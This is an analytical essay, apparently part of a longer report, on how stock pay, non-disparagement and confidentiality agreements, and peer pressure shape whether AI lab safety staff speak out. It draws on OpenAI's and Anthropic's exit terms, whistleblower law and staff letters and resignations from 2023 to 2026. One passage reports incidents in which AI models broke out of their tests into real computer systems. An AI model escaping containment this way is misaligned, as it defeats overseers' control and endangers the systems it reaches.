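The effect of departures on the lab's judgment will depend on who leaves. If people who came for the money leave, those who remain may care more about safety on average. If sceptics who were waiting to sell leave, the lab will become more confident in its plans. Anthropic could find out which has happened by asking safety staff about the main risks before the lock-up ends and again a year later. It could compare the first answers of those who left with the first answers of those who stayed, then compare both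 sets of answers from those who stayed to see whether they had changed their minds.

### Many safety researchers in one company

People who leave one lab often join another, so a sceptic who leaves OpenAI may still work in the industry. SignalFire found that engineers were eight times more likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to move from DeepMind to Anthropic than the reverse. Zeki more recently found that a quarter of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind in the past year went to Anthropic. These figures aren't specific to safety researchers, but Anthropic's origins and reputation make it likely that they have moved in the same direction.

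Suppose two labs each have 100 safety staff, including 30 sceptics, and 15 sceptics move from the first lab to the second. Sceptics now make up 18% of the first team and 39% of the second. At the second lab they have allies, and managers who ignored them would risk losing a large part of the team at once. But the first lab may still launch a dangerous model, and it now has half as many people likely to object. If the least careful lab causes most of the danger, the move has increased the overall risk.

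Concentration also leaves fewer experts outside the company who are free to criticise it. The researcher who joined Anthropic in late 2025 took this worry seriously, along with the risks of groupthink and of depending too much on one company. They joined anyway because they thought their particular work would be more useful there and saw some benefit in having more colleagues with the same concerns.

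Anthropic still faces criticism from outside. Nolan reports that some prominent figures in AI safety openly broke with the company in the months before the listing. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said many researchers he knew considered Anthropic the company most likely "to get everyone killed". On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, including a researcher who had resigned from the company in September.

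We don't see the people who hold back, though. Someone who hopes to work at Anthropic has a reason to be polite about it, and the larger its share of the field's jobs, the more people have that reason. One applicant described the culture interview to Axios only anonymously, for fear of hurting future job opportunities. If people are that cautious about an interview question, some are probably also cautious about saying that a model is unsafe.

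## What can exit agreements stop former staff from saying?

Former safety staff should be well placed to criticise a lab, because they know how it works and no longer have a job there to lose. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and threatening to take back stock they had already earned if they refused.

### The paperwork

Piper (2024) first reported the story on May 17 in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, an article for the news site Vox. Five days later, Vox published documents that show how the arrangement worked.

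OpenAI's restrictions on former staff started with the contracts that governed their equity. The *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) required anyone who left OpenAI to sign a general release of claims within 60 days or lose all their stock, including vested stock. A release of claims is a promise not to sue over past events, and companies often ask for one. But this contract let OpenAI decide what wording was acceptable, so the company could add other promises.

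Departing staff who signed the release that OpenAI (2024) sent them promised not to make "disparaging" or "derogatory" statements calculated to harm the company's reputation. The promise had no end date and no exception for true statements. Staff also had to keep the terms secret "now and forever", except from a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and close family. In return, they kept stock that had already vested. If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity and claim damages and legal fees.

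The equity contract gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release, but the release they received expired after seven. When one employee asked for two more weeks to review it, a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Vox reported that most people gave in. A California employment lawyer told Vox that threatening vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

People disagreed about how much criticism the release ruled out. Piper describes it as a lifelong ban on criticising the company. Beth Barnes, who signed it and later led research at the evaluation group METR, assumed that it couldn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. Barnes later received legal advice that the whole agreement was probably unenforceable, and explained this in the discussion of *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a public list of former staff. Testing this could have been expensive,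 because the release sent disputes to private arbitration, where each side paid half the cost and the loser generally paid the winner's legal fees.

### Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo, the governance researcher who quit in April 2024, did not sign the exit agreement. He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, although he wasn't yet sure what he would say.

He estimated that the stock he expected to lose made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, and said he didn't know whether giving it up was worth it. Refusing the release also didn't free him to reveal what he had learned at work, because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

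Few people could afford to refuse as Kokotajlo did, and the public would benefit most if they spoke out. But because he had not promised to keep the agreement's terms secret, he could tell people what refusing had cost him.

### OpenAI's account

OpenAI told Piper that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people refused to sign. Sam Altman, the chief executive, repeated this on May 18, apologised for the provision and wrote that he "did not know this was happening". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

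OpenAI may well never have cancelled any vested stock, but that doesn't show the threat was harmless, because the company has almost nobody to punish if nearly everyone signs.

The claim that executives didn't know is harder to accept. Altman's signature appears three times on the 2023 equity contract, and Kwon's is on an exit letter that repeats the 60-day demand. Both men could therefore have known about the terms, but they may have signed without reading closely, as executives sometimes do. When Vox asked how the clauses got into the contract without Altman's knowledge, OpenAI did not directly answer.

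On May 23 OpenAI wrote to former staff that it would not cancel their vested stock, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. This promise should have covered Kokotajlo. OpenAI also said it would remove non-disparagement terms from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the release covered a majority of past employees.

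Some emails released the recipient from the non-disparagement clause. In others, OpenAI said only that it "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which left it able to change its mind. Barnes noted that the original contract could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal status of an email was unclear. Someone who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 noticed that their email let them criticise the company but did not clearly let them reveal that they had ever promised not to. They had to ask the human resources department for permission to disclose that they had been released.

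At least some former staff have since spoken freely. Fortune (2025) reports that Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher who had moved to Anthropic, called Altman "a person of low integrity" in a court declaration.

### Control over who can sell

A private company can punish a critic by shutting them out of tender offers, without cancelling any shares. OpenAI's 2023 contract let the company decide who could take part.

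One departing employee refused to sign the exit agreement and hired a lawyer. According to Vox, OpenAI then stopped saying it could cancel his equity and instead warned that he would not be eligible for future tender offers. The company could have carried out that threat and still truthfully said that it had never taken back anyone's vested stock.

Suppose Ruth has left a private lab with vested shares worth $4 million on paper. If the company shuts her out of tender offers, she has to wait for a stock market listing that may never come, so she would value the shares at $2 million. If she thinks publishing a critical article carries a 20% chance of exclusion, its expected cost to her is $400,000. That belief can deter her from publishing even if the company never excludes anyone.

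When Vox asked about this tactic, OpenAI replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work", and that it didn't expect this to change. That should reassure people who join a competitor, but OpenAI didn't mention people who criticise the company. The 2023 contract also let OpenAI buy out a former employee's stake at fair market value whenever it chose. A critic bought out this way would be paid but would miss any later rise in the stake's value.

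A company loses most of this power when it lists its shares, because former employees can then sell theirs to anyone. Anthropic's former staff should be able to do so once the lock-up ends.

A company has even less hold over people who leave before any of their stock vests. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic over safety in September 2026, told Axios that he left two months before his first shares would have vested. He still holds stock in OpenAI, his previous employer and one of Anthropic's main competitors.

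### Anthropic's agreements

In the summer of 2024, Anthropic cofounder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the company had also included non-disparagement terms by default in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said that Anthropic had never tied them to vested equity and had been removing them since June 1. People who had already signed could now say so, and the company would not enforce the terms against anyone who raised safety concerns.

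McCandlish also wrote that some earlier agreements had been "unclear" about whether people could mention the agreements themselves. A former employee replied that theirs had explicitly forbidden it. McCandlish then explained that he meant only that everyone was now free to disclose these agreements, and was not denying that Anthropic had offered secret ones. The company would still honour its obligations under mutual agreements. It later released that former employee from the whole clause, not just the part that covered safety.

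Anthropic's terms put less pressure on people than OpenAI's did, because someone who refuses to sign loses severance but keeps the stock they have earned. Companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off, often a few weeks' or months' extra pay. But the secrecy misled outsiders just as much, because they couldn't tell that a former employee had promised not to criticise the company.

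Clauses that restrict what former staff can say are common in severance agreements, and there is a reasonable argument for them. A dismissed employee may give a one-sided account, and the company may be unable to answer without revealing private information about that person or their colleagues. That is a good reason to discourage public quarrels about a dismissal, but not to silence one of the few people who know how a dangerous model performed in tests.

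### The rules in 2026

In the 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage employees, job candidates or former employees from raising safety concerns in public. It can still use such terms for other subjects, but they must let people raise safety concerns and reveal that the terms exist.

It may be hard to say what counts as a safety concern. If Ruth says her former managers ignored people who disagreed with them, she is complaining about both management and safety. Anthropic's board can also change the policy, so she would be safer if her exit agreement contained the same exception.

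For OpenAI, the best guide is still its May 2024 promise to drop the terms from its standard exit papers. It is unclear how closely its current papers follow that promise. OpenAI's arbitration agreement for job applicants lets them report to government agencies, but it doesn't settle what departing staff may say in public.

It is also unclear what Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI ask departing safety staff to sign. The 2024 disclosures concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, which does not mean that the other companies' terms are milder. A commenter on the list of former OpenAI staff mentioned a time-limited non-solicitation clause with Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company. Such clauses typically restrict recruiting former colleagues or approaching customers rather than criticism, and one person's contract is weak evidence of what others signed.

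### Confidentiality may matter more

Even if labs ended non-disparagement terms, as lab employees demanded in their "right to warn" letter of June 2024, confidentiality agreements would still limit what former staff can say. Nearly everyone at a lab signs one on joining, and it usually continues after they leave. The table shows how each kind of agreement would typically affect Ruth.

| What Ruth says after leaving | Breaks a confidentiality agreement? | Breaks a non-disparagement agreement? |
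|---|---|---|
| "The model passed the warning threshold in three runs out of ten." | Yes | Possibly |
| "The company's published safety report is careless." | No | Yes |
| "Our unpublished safeguard works very well." | Yes | No |

OpenAI's 2024 release defined confidential information very broadly, covering trade secrets and computer programs but also policies, staffing, practices and "philosophies". Read literally, the release could forbid Ruth to explain how her managers usually reacted to bad test results.

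Barnes thought that confidentiality restrained safety criticism more than non-disparagement terms did, because the most useful criticism usually depends on something a person saw at work. Barnes also noted that labs can discourage criticism informally, such as by being less willing to collaborate on research or by making life harder for a critic's friends inside the company. Some researchers would also rather be neutral experts than campaigners. Barnes never worried about financial penalties, but wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that labs would continue to share confidential information.

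Labs have good reasons to keep some things secret. For example, a detailed account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack could help a real attacker. But secrecy also gives the company an advantage in public arguments. If Ruth says only that she has lost confidence in the company, outsiders can't tell whether she has good reasons. The company can respond by publishing a few reassuring test results, while she can't publish the worrying ones.

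### What the law already forbids

US law limits what these agreements can prevent, mainly by protecting people who report illegal conduct. A rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the agency, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule applies to private companies as well as listed ones.

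The SEC also objects to agreements that allow such reports but remove the reward for making them. In 2023 it fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 over exit agreements that made employees give up whistleblower awards. OpenAI's 2024 release similarly let people give information to any state or federal agency, but made them waive any money they might recover as a result.

In July 2024 whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI. They alleged that its agreements made staff give up whistleblower awards and get the company's consent before disclosing confidential information to federal authorities. The published release gives some support to the first allegation but not to the second, although the complaint also concerned other agreements. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. It is unclear whether the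 SEC acted, because it investigates in private and usually announces a result only if it brings a case.

Securities law would help Ruth if the company had misled its investors about the danger, but much less if it had described the risk honestly and launched the model anyway.

Federal labour law protects employees who act together over their working conditions. In 2023 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that an employer may not offer severance terms that make workers give up these rights through broad promises of silence. A later board can reverse that decision. The law also excludes supervisors, who probably include most heads of safety teams, and it is unclear whether a danger to the public counts as a working condition.

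In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, a non-disparagement clause cannot stop an employee from speaking about discrimination, harassment or retaliation at work (Fortune, 2024). State law also protects speech about other workplace conduct that the employee reasonably believes is illegal. It generally gives people at least five business days to consult a lawyer about an exit agreement, a minimum that a seven-day deadline can meet exactly.

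None of these rules clearly protects a former employee who tells the public that a legal launch was reckless. Whistleblower statutes protect some further disclosures, but mostly those made to officials or managers.

### Silence as evidence

If several safety researchers who left a lab may have promised to keep quiet about it, their silence is weaker evidence that they had no serious complaints.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a departing researcher has serious concerns. Suppose also that 60% of people with such concerns would speak out if free to, and that people without them never complain. If the researcher is free to speak and stays silent, the chance falls from 50% to 29%.

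If exit agreements silence nine out of ten of those who would have spoken, only 6% of the worried people speak out. Silence then offers almost no reassurance, because it lowers the chance only from 50% to about 48%.

A secret agreement does more damage than one that people know about. An outsider who knows about the agreement will give a former employee's silence little weight, but one who doesn't will still put the chance of serious concerns at 29% and so trust the lab too much, an error that can grow with each silent departure.

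The same problem affects people who move into jobs overseeing the labs. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, published soon after the Vox reports, noted that former OpenAI staff held senior posts at the US and British government AI safety institutes and at private evaluation groups. It argued that the public can't easily trust someone to judge a company they may be forbidden to criticise. One commenter replied that people in those jobs already have a reason to avoid attacking companies in public, since they need to look impartial, and that they might not feel constrained in their official work. That may be true of many of them, but a non-disparagement agreement could still stop them from speaking out if something serious happened and they decided it mattered more than looking impartial.

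### Recording who is free to speak

The list's name refers to warrant canaries, which are statements by a company that it has never received a secret government demand for its customers' data. If the company later receives one, it may be forbidden to say so, but it can remove the statement. The list differs slightly in that former OpenAI staff who are free to criticise the company say so publicly, to make the silence of the others more noticeable.

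Its compilers estimated that more than 500 people might have signed OpenAI's agreements. At first only five had publicly reported being released from them. Several others, including Geoffrey Irving, research director at the British institute, wrote in to say they had never signed, and the compilers corrected their entries.

With so few replies, we can infer almost nothing from someone's absence from the list. Suppose OpenAI had released 400 of the 500 people and only five of them said so. Of the 495 who stayed silent, 100 would still be under the agreement, so the chance that a silent person was still bound would be 20.2%, compared with 20% before anyone replied. If 360 of the 400 had replied, 140 people would have stayed silent and the chance would be 71%.

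People may not reply because they haven't heard of the list, don't want to attract attention, or think, like the former employee who wrote to human resources, that they still can't mention the agreement. A lab could spare outsiders much of this guesswork by publishing its standard exit agreement and saying how many people have signed a different one.

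## What have lab employees done when the stakes were high?

Lab employees have had several chances since 2023 to take a public stand on how their companies are run. Hundreds have signed letters and a few have resigned. None faced quite the decision that Ruth faces, and many did not work on safety. But we can compare what they did with what they stood to lose, and ask how well money, loyalty and pressure from colleagues explain their choices.

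### The letter that brought back Sam Altman

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. According to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023), by the end of Monday 747 of the company's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors reversed the decision and resigned. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and two of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

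TIME explains that OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits because the company wanted to protect its work on powerful AI from commercial pressure. The letter therefore shows how staff reacted when the board used that freedom, though not in a dispute about whether a particular model was safe. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who left, later testified that the board was worried about lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior leaders (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

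Many employees had a lot of money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital were planning to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. They had not yet sent the money, and the sale was at risk if Altman did not return, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. Sohail's *Most OpenAI Employees Did Not Want To Work For Microsoft* summarises Business Insider's interviews with current and former staff. A typical equity package was worth $2 million over four years. One employee said that Altman was not the best chief executive, but that millions of dollars were at stake.

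According to the same account, the threat to join Microsoft was a bluff. Microsoft had promised to match everyone's pay, but only verbally, and one employee doubted that it would make up for the equity they would lose.

Money explains why employees wanted Altman back better than it explains why each of them signed. Suppose an employee held $2 million in stock that would become worthless without him, and one more signature raised the chance of his return by 0.01 percentage points. Signing would be worth $200 to that employee. Suppose also that refusing to sign carried a 1% chance that Altman would return, notice the missing name and deny the employee $500,000 in future stock grants. The expected loss would be $5,000. These invented numbers show how fear of standing out could matter more to each person than the share sale. The sale would still matter indirectly, because it gave everyone a reason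 to want their colleagues to sign.

The speed of the signing also suggests peer pressure. On Monday, Fortune (2023) reported that more than 500 people had signed, which left a couple of hundred who had not. By the end of the day only 23 had not signed, and managers could have worked out who they were. Some employees told Business Insider that they had felt pressured. The last 200 or so signatures are therefore weaker evidence of what people thought than the first 500.

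Employees also had non-financial reasons to distrust the board. In their letter, they accused the directors of giving no evidence against Altman, negotiating in bad faith and being willing to destroy the company, according to Fortune (2023). Someone with no stock might have signed for those reasons. Loyalty was probably a reason to sign too. McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and his cofounder Greg Brockman phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup".

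Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, was one of the directors who had removed Altman and had written the board a memo describing a "consistent pattern of lying", so lack of evidence can't explain why he signed. He later testified that he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). Staff had also pressed him to change sides, and he owned a large stake in the company, which Republic World reports was worth about $5 billion by November 2025. Any of these could have influenced him, and he may not know how much each one did.

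Distrust of the board probably started the revolt, since the directors never gave staff a convincing explanation. The pending sale made the matter urgent, and peer pressure is the most likely reason support became almost unanimous. But we can't measure how much each contributed, because nearly everyone signed. If half the staff had refused, we could have checked whether those who refused owned less stock or knew Altman less well.

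We also don't know how many safety staff signed. Kokotajlo later estimated that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety, so the 23 who held out could have included most of them. At least one person who worked on safety disliked the result. Rosie Campbell, who was then at OpenAI and later worked on its AGI readiness team, testified that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced.

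### Thirteen signatures

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published the "right to warn" letter. They asked AI companies to let staff criticise them over risks and to support a culture of open criticism. Six signed anonymously, according to The Hill.

Only five signers still worked at one of the companies. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave his name. The other four worked at OpenAI and signed anonymously, although almost the entire staff of OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Altman seven months earlier.

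Fear of retaliation is an obvious explanation for the small number of signers, and the 2024 letter was partly about that fear. OpenAI had withdrawn its threat to cancel former employees' vested stock only 12 days earlier, and current staff could still lose their jobs and unvested shares. But the two letters differed in other ways. The organisers of the 2024 letter may have asked only a few people they trusted, and some employees who cared about safety may have disagreed with its demands. We therefore can't infer from the number of signers how many people agreed but were afraid to say so.

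Former employees who have kept their stock can also lose money by speaking out. In April 2025, 12 former OpenAI employees, most of whom had worked on safety or policy, filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit over the company's plan to change its structure. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune that much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he stood to lose a lot if Musk won. He had nothing to lose by staying out of the case. He had moved to Anthropic, which might benefit from a rival's troubles, but he was still risking a large loss for a remote gain. His case shows that owning a lot of stock doesn't always keep people quiet, at least once they have left.

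### Two resignations on one day

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, both left their jobs on February 9, 2026. Their public statements give very different amounts of detail.

Sharma had helped develop defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism and had written one of the first AI safety cases. In the resignation letter he published in *Why I Left Anthropic*, he told colleagues that "the world is in peril" from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, both in himself and at a company where "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". But he praised Anthropic's willingness to make difficult decisions, and said he had achieved what he wanted there and hoped to study poetry.

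In his letter, Sharma names no launch or decision that he opposed. NDTV's *Anthropic's Head Of AI Safety Quits, Warns Of 'World In Peril'* noted that he left days after Anthropic released its model Claude Opus 4.6, and that people online wondered whether the company had rushed the release. Nothing in the letter confirms this. Sharma described the pressures in more detail in two internal documents, one about transparency and accountability, but he says in a footnote that confidentiality agreements prevent him from sharing them.

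Sharma probably gave up a good deal of money by resigning. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* reports that he joined in August 2023. If his first stock grant vested evenly over four years, he forfeited about three-eighths of it. Anthropic was holding a share sale the month he resigned, but it was open to former employees, so he may still have been able to take part.

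Sharma's departure is therefore fair evidence that a senior safety researcher will give up unvested stock. It does little to show that Anthropic overrode a safety objection, because a wish for a different life would explain much of the letter just as well.

Hitzig announced in a New York Times essay that she had resigned from OpenAI over its introduction of advertisements in ChatGPT. She had spent two years guiding safety policies and helping to shape how the company built and priced its models, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). She worried that advertising based on what people had told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationships and religious beliefs could manipulate them, though she did not think advertising was wrong in itself. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer*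 adds that she did not trust OpenAI to keep its promises about advertising.

Outsiders can assess Hitzig's complaint because anyone can see whether ChatGPT shows ads. Ruth could not explain her objection as easily because it depends on confidential test results. This may be one reason public resignations tend to concern visible products or very general dangers. The amount of money Hitzig gave up is unknown, but after two years she would normally have had unvested stock to lose.

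### Signing with the executives

On July 28, 2026, employees of several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, had 1,134 signers on the first day, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by August 2, according to the blogger Willison.

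The table uses a copy of the first day's list that a GitHub user saved (akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*).

| Employer | Signers | Share of signers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| Others | 18 | 2% |

Anthropic's signers amounted to about a tenth of its November staff. The share in July was probably somewhat higher, because the company has been growing quickly.

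We can't tell from the list what share of safety staff signed. Many people gave no job title, and many others called themselves a "member of technical staff", which could describe almost any job at these companies. Nicholas Joseph, who leads the team that trains the base models behind Claude, used that title. The signers included senior safety staff at OpenAI, Google and Meta, but also recruiters, salespeople and a labour economist.

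Most of them probably risked little by signing in public. Dario Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI employees who signed were agreeing with their company, which issued a statement in support, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. Altman said the company had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

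The request was also mild, since the signatories asked for the means to slow down later and did not ask any lab to stop now. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic commented that he did not believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Someone could sign the statement and still approve a risky launch without contradicting themselves.

The effect on the signers' stock is hard to predict. A slowdown might reduce a lab's expected profits, but it might also protect the leading labs from being overtaken. One OpenAI employee called his endorsement "a bit" conflicted because he opposed regulatory capture, in which companies turn regulation to their own advantage. Joshua Achiam also signed by name. He had confirmed in court that his OpenAI equity was worth more than $10 million (The American Bazaar, 2026). He hoped any such tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

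Even with this support from leadership, 267 people, nearly a quarter of the signers, signed anonymously. Some may have feared a manager who disagreed with the statement, and others may have wanted to avoid attention online or trouble with a future employer. In 2024, when no company had helped write the letter, almost half signed anonymously.

A few signers went further than their executives. Swante Scholz of Google wrote that he worried his company was contributing to a race that made catastrophe more likely. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, called it "insane and suicidal" for the industry to try to build machines smarter than humans without a way to control them. In about 20 of the 70 public comments, the writers blame a race or competitive pressure, which lets them express serious worry without accusing a colleague of a bad decision.

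A letter about military AI earlier in 2026 was probably riskier to sign, because the signers were opposing terms that their own managers might have wanted to accept. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees urged limits on military uses while their employers were reportedly negotiating to accept a government arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The signers argued that officials were trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, and that employees could resist by showing one another where they stood.

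### Coxon leaves and Hubinger stays

Jacob Coxon signed *Pacing the Frontier* while working at Anthropic and resigned about six weeks later. In a post that more than 100 million people saw, he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that could improve itself. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*, reports that Coxon thought that staff at OpenAI had not absorbed how much was at stake, and that staff at Anthropic understood the danger but felt they had to get there first.

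Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge amount of data before later training refines it, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). He was not one of the company's safety staff, so although his resignation shows what a worried researcher may do, he was not giving up a job in which he could have objected to launches.

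He left Anthropic in September, after four months, and his first shares would have vested in November, after six. Suppose he had a $4 million grant vesting evenly over four years. By staying two more months he would have kept $500,000, which is far less than the whole grant but still a lot to give up for two months. The other $3.5 million was for work after November, and he would have lost some of it by leaving at any time before the four years were up.

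That choice is hard to explain by greed. Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned OpenAI stock, which may have made it easier to give up the Anthropic shares. But the OpenAI stock gave him little reason to exaggerate, since he criticised both companies and the slowdown he wanted could hurt OpenAI too. He did gain a lot of attention, which can also influence what people say.

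Coxon also told Axios that he expected pressure to race would lead Anthropic to cut corners later, but that he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors. That admission makes his warning more credible in one respect, because someone trying to damage the company could have made a worse accusation. But it also means his resignation is not evidence of a suppressed safety finding. He described what "sometimes feels like" excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China, which he said helped people justify pressing ahead. If he is right, belief in a dangerous rival, which could change Ruth's calculations, is common at Anthropic.

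Two people who lead safety research at Anthropic supported parts of his account and stayed at the company. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade above 10%. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for making superintelligence safe and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads the company's work on cognitive oversight, wrote in a personal capacity that the more senior employees were the more worried ones. He thought companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

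Working at Anthropic had not convinced Hubinger and Marks that AI was safe, and they said so publicly while the company was preparing to list its shares. This is evidence against a simple version of the worry that stock pay makes safety staff less independent.

An employee's warning about extreme risks is weaker evidence of how they would act at a critical moment, because Anthropic's own leaders give similar warnings and an employee can agree with them while supporting every launch. Believing in a large danger can even be a reason to stay. If Hubinger thinks a less careful company would make the outcome worse, raising his estimate of the danger from 10% to 20% might make him more determined to keep working at Anthropic. Telling the board that next week's model must wait six weeks would be different, because it would directly oppose what colleagues were trying to do.

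Coxon and Hubinger could therefore agree about most of the facts and disagree about what a responsible person should do. Coxon thought leaving might help change the conditions of the race and urged other researchers to consider leaving too. Someone who stays can keep working on the problem and argue from inside the lab. We can't tell from either choice alone whose judgment is more independent.

### When staff changed a decision

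The clearest case of lab employees reversing a decision is still November 2023, when they helped undo the board's dismissal of Altman within five days. They had unusual power because they acted together, wanted the same thing as the investors, and could credibly threaten to resign en masse. An evaluator who wants to delay a launch will rarely have any of these advantages.

For 2025 and 2026, the best evidence comes from pauses in training after a series of incidents in which AI models broke out of their tests and into real computer systems. Nolan reports that OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated, "partly in response" to the rising concern behind the July statement. If so, employees may have helped slow some of the most valuable work at both companies.

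It is hard to know how much they contributed. The break-ins would have given the companies an obvious reason to pause even if nobody had signed anything, and executives had publicly backed the statement. Reports also differ on what stopped. Huamani (2026), in *'Gambling with our lives'*, writes that both companies said they were pausing some evaluations, which would usually cost much less than a pause in training. OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on August 28, a month after the statement appeared.

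To show that an objection changed a decision, we would want to know what managers planned beforehand, who objected, and what the managers did afterwards. If a launch slips by three weeks after a safety researcher complains, the cause may be the complaint or a late data centre. Emails and meeting notes could often settle this, but companies seldom publish them.

### Objections nobody hears about

Most disagreement inside a lab never becomes public. Sutskever wrote his memo about Altman in 2023. He answered questions about it in open court in 2026 because Musk had sued. The documents in which Sharma described pressures at Anthropic are still secret. Public letters and resignations are therefore a small and unusual sample of what employees do.

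Because some cases never become public, a lab could look either worse or better than it is. If Ruth asks for the six-week trial and her manager agrees, the lab postpones the launch and nobody outside hears why. If she asks and then gives way, or decides not to ask, outsiders see a normal launch. They are most likely to hear about her if she loses the argument, resigns over it, and can explain why without breaking a confidentiality agreement.

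Suppose that evaluators at one lab raise 40 serious objections in a year. Managers accept 30 of them, nine evaluators live with being overruled, and one resigns in public. At a second lab, 40 evaluators see equally serious problems, but only one objects, and that evaluator is overruled and resigns in public. Both labs have had one public resignation, even though the first usually listens to its safety staff and the second almost never hears from them.

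## Should safety staff be paid in cash instead of stock?

A lab that wants to hear more objections could reduce the financial risk of raising them. In 2024 a critic of the AI companies proposed doing this by paying risk evaluators in cash.

The critic considered giving stock to the people who judge whether a model is safe a more basic failure than the technical problems safety researchers usually debate, because a company could fix it by changing a few contracts.

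The benefit of paying Ruth in cash depends on when the lab pays it. In the earlier example, half of her 100,000 shares were unvested, and her expected loss was $41,500 from a fall in the share price and $415,000 from leaving. Replacing her stock with cash that vested on the same schedule would remove the first loss but not the second, so her expected loss from objecting would fall by only about 9%. To remove the rest, the lab would have to pay the cash as she earns it, but labs use vesting because it keeps people from leaving.

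### Can the labs afford it?

In 2024 some people objected that AI companies pay in stock because they are short of cash. By one estimate, a mid-level engineer earned $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for 1,000 such employees would have cost around $600 million a year. But only a small fraction of those employees worked on evaluations, and OpenAI could probably have raised the full $600 million from investors.

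Pay has risen since then, but the companies also have more money. In August 2026 Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000 (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). The company doesn't publish its yearly stock grants per employee. OpenAI's average of $1.5 million in stock pay for 2025 is a better guide to them than the $43.9 million average from EconoTimes, which covers several years' holdings.

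Paying 50 evaluators $1.5 million each in cash would cost $75 million a year. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October and took in $16.8 billion in the third quarter, so $75 million is about ten hours' revenue. Even at $5 million per evaluator, the total would be less than a day and a half of revenue.

A lab could pay all its safety staff in cash instead of stock without much trouble, because there are so few of them. Olson (2026) roughly estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. If one lab employed 300 of them, replacing their stock would cost $450 million a year.

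These figures overstate the extra cost of paying cash, because instead of giving Ruth shares, a listed company could sell them to the public and pay her the proceeds.

The harder problem is that employees may value the stock at more than its market price. If Ruth expects the shares to double before they vest, $1.5 million in cash looks like a pay cut. The lab would have to offer her more or accept losing candidates who are very confident about its future. Losing them might help slightly when the lab is hiring evaluators, although some would be good at the work.

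### Who counts as an evaluator?

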